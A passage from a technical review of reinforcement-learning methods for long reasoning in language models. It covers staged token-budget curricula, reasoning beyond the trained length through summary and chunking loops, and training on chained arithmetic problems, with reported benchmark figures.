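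Raising the token limit doesn't always improve accuracy. After training a 1.5-billion-parameter model in stages at 8K, 16K and 24K, Song and colleagues tried three limits for the fourth stage. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 57.5% with 16K, 56.5% with 24K and 56.6% with 32K. They then trained the 16K version for a fifth stage, and 16K again scored highest, at 56.7%, against 55.6% for 24K and 53.5% for 8K. They say this small model fills a larger budget with repetition. By the third stage its answers averaged 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, so a 32K limit was of little use.

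These differences are mostly about one percentage point, too small to establish an ideal limit. Other settings mattered more. When Song and colleagues removed two auxiliary terms from the loss and trained for much longer, with the limit still at 16K, the average reached 61.6%. The larger models in the other projects kept improving at limits above 16K, so any best limit for the small model probably doesn't apply to them.

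The same experiments suggest that short budgets can make a model's choices less varied. Song and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures this variety, and found that it soon fell close to zero with fixed limits of 4K, 8K or 12K tokens but settled at a steady level with 16K or more. When entropy is low, the rollouts in a group resemble one another, so more of the groups provide no training signal. But they also found that entropy collapsed during the last and longest stage of DeepScaleR's run, so a large budget doesn't guarantee variety.

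### From 40K to 80K, and an instability on the way

MiniMax took staged budgets much further. It first trained M1 with a limit of 40K, then continued through 48K, 56K, 64K and 72K to 80K. For the extension it removed problems that the 40K model solved easily, and added weight to hard mathematics and programming. It released both versions, and their scores (in percent) were:

| Test | 40K version | 80K version |
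|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| TAU-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8 | 63.5 |

Scores rose by two or three points in mathematics and programming contests and by more on logic puzzles. They barely changed in software repair and fell in customer service. The 80K version had more training, harder problems and a larger budget during the test. MiniMax did not test the 40K version with an 80K budget, so the table can't show what the longer training episodes added, or whether the skill from 40K episodes would have carried over to 80K without further training.

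Late in training at each new token limit, the ends of M1's long outputs became garbled. MiniMax traced this to wrong answers, which lengthened faster than correct ones and reached the limit sooner. The late positions in a rollout then contained mostly wrong answers, and M1's loss gave every token in a batch equal weight. Training therefore mostly penalized what the model wrote at those positions, with few correct examples to reinforce.

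This is nearly the reverse of GRPO's length bias. Dividing by length penalizes long wrong answers too little, while dropping the division, as M1's formula did, lets those answers dominate the training signal. MiniMax combined the two ways of averaging and set a tighter limit on the size of each update. It also stopped any rollout in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%, a sign that the model was repeating itself. MiniMax used fewer synthetic puzzles as well, because they had made the problem worse by producing repetitive outputs.

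### The case for training at full length from the start

Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-4.5, reached the opposite conclusion about staging. Using a smaller experimental model, it compared reinforcement learning with a 64K-token limit throughout to a schedule that raised the limit in steps to 64K. The single-stage run ended with higher accuracy. The staged run lost accuracy early and did not recover it in the final stage at 64K.

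Their explanation is that the model had already learned by imitation to write answers of up to 64K tokens before reinforcement learning began, and that training with shorter limits then made it lose that ability. Average answer length fell, and the model did not fully regain the ability when the limit rose again.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Skywork and AceReason-Nemotron models had also learned long reasoning by imitation. DeepSeek had trained their starting models on solutions of up to 32,768 tokens. Both models' responses got shorter under the 8K limit, and both models recovered. Chen and colleagues were surprised by how much their own model improved after the switch to 16K because, by their account, an earlier project by Wen and colleagues had also reported that an 8K stage initially harmed larger models. Recovery may depend on how far the first limit is below the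 length the model already uses, and on how long training continues afterwards. None of the experiments described here varied these two factors systematically.

An early token cap probably does less damage to a base model that has yet to learn long reasoning than to a model that already depends on it. R1-Zero, for example, began with answers of a few hundred tokens, far below its first limit, so the limit cut off little at first.

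Khatri and colleagues studied how the budget affects the whole course of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, once with a budget of 14K and once with 32K. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve for the success rate R on problems held back from training, as a function of the computation C spent so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

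| Run | Ceiling (A) | Halfway point (M), in processor hours | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14K budget | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 32K budget | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 14K budget, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |

The 32K run needed more than four times as much computation as the 14K run to reach half its eventual gain. According to the fitted curves, after 16,000 processor hours the 14K run had made about 97% of its eventual gain and the 32K run only about 66%. But the 32K run's ceiling was 0.035 higher. Khatri and colleagues repeated one training recipe three times and estimated an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the difference is probably real, though not large. Tests on AIME problems showed the same pattern.

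These results help reconcile the other comparisons. A short token budget looks better when training uses little compute, because the model learns faster under it, but it limits performance when training uses a lot. A curriculum that raises the budget during training could in principle combine the faster early learning with the higher eventual performance, but Khatri and colleagues trained the two budgets separately and did not test switching between them.

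The run with larger batches kept the 14K budget but used 2,048 rollouts per update instead of 768. Its ceiling and halfway point were almost the same as those of the 32K run, so increasing length is not the only way to raise the ceiling. Larger batches and longer budgets both increase the number of tokens per update, which may account for part of the gain in each case, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate that effect from the benefit of longer reasoning.

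### How much a curriculum saves

To estimate the potential saving, suppose a developer runs 80% of rollouts with a limit of 8K tokens, 15% with 16K and 5% with 32K, and that every rollout uses its full budget. The baseline is the same number of rollouts, all at 32K.

| Budget | Share of rollouts | Cost, as a share of training entirely at 32K |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 80% | 20% |
| 16K | 15% | 7.5% |
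| 32K | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 32.5% |

If every rollout ran to its limit, the curriculum would use less than a third of the tokens of training at 32K throughout. The actual reduction is usually smaller because most rollouts end before the limit. In the AceReason-Nemotron run, outputs averaged about 4,000 tokens late in the 8K stage and 6,500 in the 16K stage. If they averaged 8,000 under a 32K limit, the same schedule would use about 57% of the tokens of training at 32K throughout. Training time could fall by more than token use, since a low limit shortens the slowest rollouts.

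A curriculum may also need more rollouts to recover from the early loss of accuracy. If it needed 50% more, the figure in the table would rise from 32.5% to about 49%. Where the loss is permanent, as in the GLM-4.5 experiment, the developer saves computation but gets a weaker model.

None of this is extrapolation in the sense defined earlier, because by the end of a curriculum the model has trained at the final length. Its success there is S(32K, 32K), reached with less compute. A test of extrapolation would give the model a larger token budget after the 8K stage without training it further. He and colleagues came close when they ran their 8K checkpoint with a 32K budget, but it only matched the starting model, which had already learned from solutions of that length. Their result shows that a short stage can preserve a long-range skill, but it doesn't show that a short stage can create one.

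Models may be able to use a larger token budget before they have trained with it. The length and accuracy of R1-Zero's answers jumped as soon as its token limit doubled, and the other models' answers also began to lengthen right after an increase. But training continued under the new limits in all of these runs, so it is unclear whether the models could already use the extra tokens or quickly learned to.

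Developers of agents use similar curricula that limit the number of actions instead of tokens. Both kinds of curriculum save a fixed fraction as long as the share of rollouts at each limit stays the same. If every limit in the table were ten times as high, the curriculum would still use 32.5% of the tokens of full-length training, but ten times as many tokens as before. The total number of tokens or actions can grow more slowly than task length only if the share of rollouts at or near full length shrinks as tasks get longer.

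## Thinking for longer than the trained token budget

Staged budgets save compute, but they still end with training at the full length. A developer would save more by training only at short lengths and allowing extra tokens at inference, provided the model extrapolates beyond the lengths it was trained on.

Many open models of 2025 gained little accuracy from thinking past their trained token budget. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, had ten of these models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, write 16 responses of up to about 32K tokens to each problem on the 2025 AIME. They then cut the responses off at shorter lengths and counted how many already contained the correct answer. Accuracy rose with length at first but hardly at all between 16K and 32K tokens.

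They estimate that 32K tokens was 1.5 to 2 times the training length of these models. That ratio seems too high for some of them, since DeepScaleR had trained with budgets of up to 24K and the models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 had learned from solutions of up to 32,768 tokens. For those models, the flat part of the curve lies partly or wholly within the trained range, which shows that they made poor use of extra tokens even at lengths covered in training.

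### Stopping early and repeating

One cause is that rollouts cut off at the token limit get no reward, so training favors finishing within the limit, even by guessing. Models keep doing this after the limit is removed. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Cache* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with a context window of about 262,000 tokens, finished 99% of its responses to competition problems within 16K tokens. A 64K budget would therefore change almost nothing for such a model.

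A model that does carry on runs into distribution shift, a mismatch between what it was trained on and what it now faces. It chooses each token based on all the text before it. After 30K tokens of reasoning, that text is longer than any it was trained to continue, and the model tends to become wordy and repeat itself. Setlur and colleagues name repetition as the main obstacle to longer reasoning in their training runs.

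Both problems appeared when Wu and colleagues made the Qwen model continue past the point where it finished, each time adding an instruction to keep thinking, worded as if the model had written it. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 46.7% on the November 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) but fell from 23.3% to 20.1% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems. After the first few continuations, the model rarely changed its answer, and later continuations were often highly repetitive.

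### When further attempts help

Setlur and colleagues use a simple model, which they call p^k, to explain what longer reasoning can gain. Suppose that a chain of thought contains up to k independent attempts at a problem, that each attempt fails with probability p, and that the model always recognizes a correct answer and stops there. It fails overall only if every attempt fails:

P(success) = 1 − p^k

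Unlike in the p^n baseline, p is here the chance of failure, so success rises with k.

The table covers a problem on which each attempt fails 80% of the time, and adds two cases to the original model. In the first, the model judges each answer correctly 90% of the time, stops at the first answer it accepts, and submits its last attempt if it rejects them all. In the second, it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

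| Attempts (k) | Perfect checking | 90% reliable checking | No ability to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 49% | 20% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% | 20% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% | 20% |

Further attempts always help a model that can check its answers perfectly. If its checking is unreliable, success levels off at about 69% because the model sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Accuracy can therefore flatten as the budget grows even if the model never repeats itself. A model that cannot check its answers gains nothing from longer reasoning and can improve only by making better first attempts.

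Setlur and colleagues tested the role of checking using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, the model combines a set of numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. Checking a candidate combination is easier than finding the right one because it takes a short calculation instead of a search. The other task, multiplying two five-digit numbers, lacks this advantage because the natural way to check the product is to multiply again.

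On Countdown, responses became longer and more accurate as the training budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens kept improving at test lengths 8 to 16 times their training budget. On multiplication, 16 times as many tokens at test time improved accuracy by at most 2%.

They then fine-tuned the Llama model on multiplication examples that included checks of intermediate products, and applied reinforcement learning again. This version wrote longer responses and did extrapolate. The p^k model predicts this change, but the examples came from stronger models, so they may also have taught the Llama model to multiply better.

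### The e3 recipe

A model that checks answers better than it solves problems can benefit from making more attempts, but it still has to learn to make them. In e3, much of that learning comes from failed rollouts. When a rollout ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of its tokens, including the one that ends the response. This raises the probability of other tokens, some of which continue the reasoning, such as "Wait". If continuing then leads to a check and a correct answer, the reward reinforces the longer pattern. Imitating correct solutions doesn't penalize stopping in this way, and it teaches the model to end where the examples ended.

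To test this, Setlur and colleagues had models learn only from successful rollouts in some training runs. On Countdown, response length and the number of attempts stopped growing, and accuracy was lower. On mathematics problems, the models also produced more endlessly repeated text when given larger budgets. A small simulation showed the same mechanism in a program that had to find one correct action among 100 and could give up at any time. Learning from failures raised its average number of attempts from 15 to 45, and the number fell again once it had found the correct action. Without learning from failures, neither its number of attempts nor its success rate increased.

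The recipe also pairs the difficulty of the problems with the budget. Setlur and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4K, 8K and 16K. The 4K model was the best at 4K but gained nothing between 8K and 32K. The 8K model extrapolated best, and at 16K it even beat the model trained at 16K. In the notation used earlier,

S(16K, 8K) > S(16K, 16K)

In this one comparison, training at the full length worked less well than training at a shorter length and extrapolating, probably because learning from long rollouts is noisy. More training might have reversed this result, since Khatri and colleagues found that a longer budget slows learning but raises the performance the model eventually reaches.

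Short training budgets work less well on hard problems. When Setlur and colleagues added hard problems to training with a budget of 8K tokens, the model learned to answer briefly because its longer attempts ran out of tokens and earned no reward. Training on easy problems alone produced better results on AIME 2025 at a test length of 32K tokens, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones.

They therefore trained on easy problems with a budget of 8K tokens, then on medium and hard ones with 16K. At each stage they chose the smallest budget that, if doubled, would improve the current model's accuracy by no more than a fifth. This lets the model finish most attempts while keeping rollouts short. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on a 2025 HMMT contest. The finished model kept improving as its budget was raised to 32K, twice the longest budget used in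 training.

That is real extrapolation within a single chain of thought, but according to Wu and colleagues, methods of this kind usually reach only about three to four times the training budget before accuracy levels off. The e3 experiments also used small models and mostly math problems, whose answers are often easier to check than to find.

### Reasoning Cache

Wu and colleagues avoid long unbroken reasoning altogether. Their method, Reasoning Cache, replaces it with a loop:

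1. The model reads the problem and its latest summary, which is blank in the first round, and reasons for up to 16K tokens.
2. It condenses the new reasoning and the old summary into a new summary of up to 2,048 tokens, usually one or two paragraphs.
3. The software discards the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model starts again from the problem and the new summary.

The model works for a set number of rounds, and its answer in the last round is the final one. Each round allows up to 16K tokens of reasoning, so 12 rounds allow 192K and 32 rounds allow 512K. Because each round also starts from only a short text, the model avoids the unfamiliar long contexts in which it would repeat itself. Stopping early also does little harm, because the next round starts anyway.

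The loop relies on models solving a problem more easily with a summary of an earlier attempt than from scratch. A summary records approaches and conclusions but drops most of the detail that led to them. Wu and colleagues tested this on the November 2025 HMMT problems, which appeared after the release of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model and method | Reasoning tokens allowed | HMMT accuracy |
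|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary reasoning | 16K | 39.8% |
| Original model, revising its full previous attempt each round | 192K | 50.0% |
| Original model with Reasoning Cache | 192K | 56.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning at 32K, then Reasoning Cache | 192K | 60.2% |
| Trained for Reasoning Cache, with Reasoning Cache | 192K | 66.3% |

With 512K tokens, the last of these models reached nearly 70%. The 40% in the often-quoted rise from 40% to nearly 70% is roughly the original model's score, so the rise reflects both training and longer thinking at test time. At 192K tokens, the loop alone accounts for about 17 of the 26.5 percentage points gained, and training for the loop accounts for the rest.

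The length of each round matters too. For the original model, cutting rounds from 16K to 8K tokens made little difference, but 4K was clearly worse. At 4K, nearly half of the attempts ended before the model reached an answer, and the summaries contained too little progress to build on. Summaries that gave only the answer also worked poorly.

### Training the later rounds

Wu and colleagues run only three rounds for each training problem and collect the summaries, because running all 32 would require the computation that the method is meant to avoid. They pick two summaries per problem, have the model write eight new attempts from each, and reward each attempt for its own correctness. The eight attempts start from the same summary, so training favors those that make better use of it. Each scored attempt is at most 16K tokens long.

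Training only on the first three rounds would never give the model a summary from round 10. The second stage of training therefore uses a replay buffer, a store of summaries from earlier training. The software draws a problem with an old summary, runs three more rounds from that summary, and adds the new summaries to the buffer. If the first pass through the problems produces summaries up to round 3, the next can reach round 6 and the one after that round 9. Each pass takes about the same amount of compute, even as the summaries build on more rounds.

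Training uses old summaries only as starting points and updates the model only on the attempts that follow. This avoids the problem of reinforcing summaries written by earlier versions of the model. The second stage raised accuracy on AIME 2025 at 192K tokens by 9.4 percentage points with the buffer and by about 4 without it. At 16K tokens, where the later rounds are not used, the gain with the buffer was only 2.7 points.

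The extra rounds also helped more than independent guesses would. On a set of problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, the trained model solved nearly 35% at least once in 16 tries of up to 256K tokens each. The original model with Reasoning Cache solved 20%. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, one 256K run was considerably more accurate than a majority vote among 16 separate 16K runs, which used the same number of tokens in total.

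Training at greater length remains a serious alternative. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version of the same model that its developer specialized for long reasoning, scored 62.5% on HMMT with an 81K-token budget and 81.3% on AIME 2025. The model trained for Reasoning Cache scored 66.3% and 74.9% with a 192K-token budget. Wu and colleagues consider HMMT the cleaner test because AIME 2025 predates the models, so its problems may be in the training data. The two models were also trained very differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

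### Keeping the last few thousand tokens

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, had already trained a model to reason in pieces, but without summaries. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their model reasons for 8K tokens, then the software deletes everything except the problem, the first 100 tokens of reasoning and the last 4K. The model writes another 4K tokens, and the cycle repeats. Five pieces give 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens. One outcome reward covers the whole sequence, so the model can learn to leave itself useful text near the end of a piece.

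Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in pieces matched or slightly beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same total budget of 24K tokens. With more tokens to think, the ordinary model stopped improving at about 24K, while the one that reasoned in pieces improved up to 128K. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only after reasoning for as many as 140K tokens.

Aghajohari and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary models stop reasoning when more of it would still improve their answers. They took the model trained in the usual way at 24K tokens and had it reason in 8K pieces without further training. Its accuracy rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from all of its reinforcement learning. They suggest that a short context makes the model behave as though it still had room to continue. The effect disappeared when the context could grow to 16K. Very short pieces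 cause the opposite problem, since related models working in 2K pieces almost never finished.

Aghajohari and colleagues continued training the 24K model for 150 steps with a total budget of 96K tokens, still in 8K pieces. The resulting model matched or exceeded the 24K model tested at 128K. The longer training therefore helped, but running the 24K model past its trained budget already gave much of the benefit. The comparison is rough because the continued run was short and used harder problems, so it is weak evidence of what full training at 96K would achieve.

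Reasoning in pieces also reduces the computation needed to train on long chains of thought. In an ordinary chain of thought, each new token depends on all earlier ones, so the computation for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the length. With pieces of fixed size, it grows in proportion to the total length. For average rollouts of about 94K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one Nvidia H100 processor would take 27 months with ordinary reasoning and 7 months with reasoning in pieces. Below about 30K tokens, the method needs slightly more computation than ordinary reasoning because the model must reprocess the carried-over text.

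Wu and colleagues compared the two loops using the original Qwen model, with no training for either loop. Keeping the last few thousand tokens raised accuracy only to about the level of ordinary reasoning, while keeping summaries raised it well above that. One likely reason is that the Markovian loop ends once the model gives an answer, whereas Reasoning Cache makes the model reconsider its answer. A fragment of reasoning may also be a more unusual starting point than a summary. However, Aghajohari and colleagues designed their loop for training.

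### Long documents

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reading, training models to answer questions about documents far longer than their 8K context. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and after each piece rewrites a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. It then answers using only the question and the memory. The reward for the final answer applies to every memory update, which trains the model to write the memory as well as use it. Reasoning Cache trains the model only to use its summaries, because rewarding the summaries directly made results worse in preliminary tests.

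Training used documents of about 60K tokens, split into about 12 pieces. The larger model (14 billion parameters) answered 83.6% of questions correctly on 56K-token documents and 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million tokens, or about 700 pieces. A similar-sized model built for contexts of a million tokens fell from 60.2% on 7K-token documents to zero at 896K. The memory loop without reinforcement learning also lost much of its accuracy as documents got longer, so reinforcement learning helped maintain accuracy on long documents.

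If lost facts caused the whole decline, and every update carried the same risk, the model would lose a necessary fact about once in 4,000 updates, which is very reliable by the standards of the p^n baseline. Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy did not fall when they placed one group of relevant facts at the start of a document and another at the end, so that the model had to preserve the first group through every update.

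But most of the added text was irrelevant. The number of facts needed for an answer stayed about the same, and the model mainly had to keep its notes unchanged for longer. This differs from a long calculation or proof, in which each piece adds results that later pieces need.

| Method | What the model keeps between pieces | Training | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Cache | a summary of up to 2,048 tokens | scored attempts of up to 16K | 512K of reasoning |
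| Markovian Thinker | the last 4K tokens of reasoning | 24K of reasoning in 8K pieces | 128K of reasoning |
| MemAgent | a memory of up to 1,024 tokens | documents of about 60K | documents of 3.5 million |

### Is this extrapolation?

All three methods work far beyond their training length in total tokens, and by that measure the two reasoning methods meet the definition of extrapolation. None of them extrapolates if length is measured by the longest unbroken stretch, because a model that reasons for 16K tokens at a time in training does the same in use. It runs more rounds, but each round is much like those in training. Xiao and Liu's proof about written steps relies on a similar limit on the input to each step.

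Even the number of rounds grows less between training and testing than the headline figures imply. Reasoning Cache was tested at 512K tokens, 32 times the length of a scored attempt. But in the first stage of training, a scored attempt could already be the fourth round, following up to 48K tokens of reasoning. Including those earlier rounds, the model had trained on sequences of up to 64K tokens, an eighth of the test length, and the replay buffer then extended these sequences further.

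Total length is still the measure that matters for a developer's costs. A developer who trains on 16K-token attempts and gets a model that benefits from 512K tokens has saved money, whether or not the model could handle 512K in one piece. The loop is part of the system people would use, and software for deployed agents relies on a similar technique, called compaction.

The results provide less evidence about longer tasks. A competition problem usually has a fairly short solution, and the model uses extra tokens for more searching and checking. Wu and colleagues classified what the model did with its summaries and found that it most often checked earlier results, followed by trying a different approach. The problems were the same length with a 512K-token budget as with a 16K one, so these experiments increased the amount of thinking but not the task horizon. They give no direct evidence that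 a model could write an argument with 32 times as many dependent steps.

### What a summary can lose

Summaries work when the model can drop most of its reasoning without losing anything it will need. Wu and colleagues expect them to fail on problems that require a search through many possibilities, because the summary has to list the ones already tried. If each failed candidate takes five tokens to record, a 2,048-token summary has room for about 400. After that, the model has to leave some out and may try them again. Serval's ledger, in which a model had to recognize any record it had seen before, would cause the same difficulty.

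Crosswords provide a partial test, since a solver needs the clues and all the words filled in so far. Aghajohari and colleagues had two larger open models attempt crosswords while keeping only the end of their earlier reasoning, without training them to work this way. On 7 × 7 grids the models did about as well as with their full reasoning, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse. They still solved some of the large puzzles, so training might narrow the gap.

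A summary can also preserve a mistake while omitting the working that would expose it. Wu and colleagues give an example about two squares that share a corner. The model places one corner of the second square wrongly, concludes that every solution shrinks that square to a point, and guesses √2. The correct answer is √3 − 1. The summary includes both the false conclusion and the guess, and the next attempt accepts the conclusion, then derives the same wrong position again. Accuracy rises with more rounds, so checking must often catch such errors, but it doesn't help when the model repeats the mistake while checking.

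The rewards have a similar limitation. Each attempt earns a reward only if it is itself correct, so the model has no direct reason to spend a round collecting partial results for later rounds to use. Wu and colleagues argue that this does little harm when every round makes some progress towards the answer. It could matter more on a task that needs several rounds of preparation before any answer is possible.

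### Newer models

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that longer thinking still brings small gains in ordinary reasoning. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,276 hard problems with a 32K-token budget. The model reached the limit on 213 of them. When Lorup let those attempts continue to 80K, it solved 32 more problems, raising overall accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the other attempts had ended on their own before 32K, so a larger budget could not help them.

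Many attempts also continued long after the model had settled on an answer. Lorup interrupted the model every 2,048 tokens and made it answer. On the hard problems, 54% of its thinking came after its answer had stopped changing. Stopping at that point would have saved those tokens, but the point can only be identified in hindsight. Stopping once the model gave the same answer at three interruptions in a row lowered its accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the problems.

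Lorup also trained the model on its own shortest correct solutions, sampled with an 8K budget. The resulting model, Concise-9B, still wrote well past 8K, averaging about 21,000 tokens per problem on competition mathematics. With a 32K budget, it was about as accurate as the original on the hard problems while writing 31% fewer tokens. But continuing its unfinished attempts to 80K solved only 11 more problems, which left it 25 behind the original (95% confidence interval 1 to 49). Most of that difference was in competition mathematics. Training on short solutions preserved most of the model's ability to think at length, but the loss was not visible at 32K.

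We can't tell from these figures whether Qwen3.5-9B extrapolates, because its developer may have trained it at lengths of 80K tokens or more. Wu and colleagues note that developers usually keep training lengths private, so outsiders have to infer them from where responses tend to end. If a leading closed model's performance levels off above some length, the cause could therefore be a trained habit of stopping, unreliable checking, or problems that need no more thought.

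## Building long training problems out of short ones

Reasoning Cache and similar loops let a model think longer about a problem of the same size. To practice tasks with more dependent steps, a model needs longer problems, which are scarce because someone has to write each one and establish its answer. Several groups have built long problems from short ones with known answers, using the answer to each problem as a number in the next.

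### A three-link chain

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, give an example made from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In outline:

1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn?
2. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times the first answer. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?
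3. Twice a week, James writes to two friends. Each letter has as many pages as the second answer. How many pages does he write in a year?

Weng earns $10, so the wallet costs $100. Betty has $50 and receives $45, which leaves her $5 short, so James writes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 pages a week, or 1,040 a year. The model gets all three questions at once and is rewarded only for the answer 1,040. If it omits the grandparents' gift, its second answer is $35 and its third is 7,280, so it receives no reward even though the rest of its work is right.

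A program can make such chains in very large numbers. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) links problems with an offset. For instance, if James's letters originally had 3 pages and the answer to Betty's problem is 5, the new text says that the number of pages is 2 less than Betty's answer. The last problem keeps its original answer, so nobody has to work out a new one. The paper's 12,000 source problems allow about 144 million ordered pairs. Linking also restores the training signal from problems that have become too easy. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original problems came to solve about 75% of them on every attempt.

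Chaining short problems together avoids the work of writing long ones, but solving a chain of five still takes roughly five times as many tokens as solving one. Training on chains therefore saves compute only if what a model learns from short chains transfers to longer ones.

### Raising the number of links in stages

Motwani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains of GSM8K problems, rewarding only the final answer. They began with single problems and added one link per stage, up to five links, training for 200 steps at each stage. The table shows percent accuracy by the number of links in the test problems.

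| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems, equal compute | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Up to 2 links | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Up to 3 links | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Up to 5 links | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

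Training on single problems hardly changed the results on chains. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so the p^n baseline predicts 39% on five links, but the model solved only 3.6%. This resembles the unstable composition that Tong and colleagues found in shortest paths. The substituted numbers could also cause some of the shortfall if they make the later problems more awkward. After the full curriculum, the baseline predicts 47% and the model reached 9.8%. Accuracy on five links therefore rose 2.75-fold, while better accuracy on single problems would explain only about a 1.2-fold increase.

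The gains extend past the trained length. The finished model solved 2 to 4% of chains with six to eight links, which the original model almost never solved. Training on up to four links raised accuracy on four-link chains from 6.7% to 18.2%. Training on at most two links raised it to 12.1%, nearly half of that gain, with half as many training steps.

Dividing the three-link score by the two-link score roughly estimates the chance of getting the third link right once the first two are right. That chance was 57% in the original model, 51% after training on up to two links and 67% after training on up to three. Training on up to two links helped with longer chains because the model got the first two links right more often. It apparently did not make the third link more reliable, which took training on three-link chains.

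Training in stages, from short chains to longer ones, was essential. When Motwani and colleagues trained only on five-link chains, accuracy on those chains fell to 1.5%, and when they mixed all lengths from the start, two-link accuracy fell to 12.7%. The likely cause is that too few attempts succeeded. The original model succeeded on 3.6% of five-link attempts, so about 75% of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. After the four-link stage, its success rate on five links was 9.2%, which would reduce that share to 46%.

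In their mathematical analysis, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of links if training starts at full length. It grows only linearly if the model nearly masters each added link before the next stage. The experiment fell well short of near-mastery, since the model moved on to five-link chains while solving 18% of four-link chains.

Training on chained arithmetic problems also improved accuracy on harder mathematics. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, or from about 1.5 to 3.2 of the 30 problems, compared with 6.88% after training on single GSM8K problems. Results in other subjects varied. Accuracy on propositional logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Accuracy on geometry fell slightly.

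### Is the skill new?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. One way to test this is to give both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If this view is right, the original model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

Motwani and colleagues ran this test on chains of six, seven and eight links, with up to 128 attempts. As the number of attempts grew, the model trained on single problems soon scored about the same as the original model. The model trained on chains was still well ahead at 128 attempts, and they conclude that it had learned something new.

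The test can't rule out that the original model had the skill in a weak form. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. On a chain of problems, moderate improvements at every link can make such a rare success fairly common, even if no link requires an unfamiliar skill.

Invented tasks give researchers more control over what a model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to combine functions in pairs it had not seen, and could also combine more than two. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach it to combine them.

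Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result with a form of arithmetic on relabeled numbers. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts was effective if the model had already been trained on worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. They note the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting length may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues began with two functions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with at least three parts, where an unprepared model may rarely earn a reward.

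In these studies, training on individual skills was not enough to make models reliably good at combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that gains on individual mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that required two of them together. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of them, whereas training on sequences improved performance on both. A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern.

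### Linked problems for stronger models

*H1* used a weak model and easy problems. *R-HORIZON* (2025) links harder problems into chains and counts a response as correct only if every answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single AIME 2025 problems and 24.6% on chains of five. The baseline, which assumes the model solves each problem in the chain independently at its single-problem accuracy, predicts 51%.

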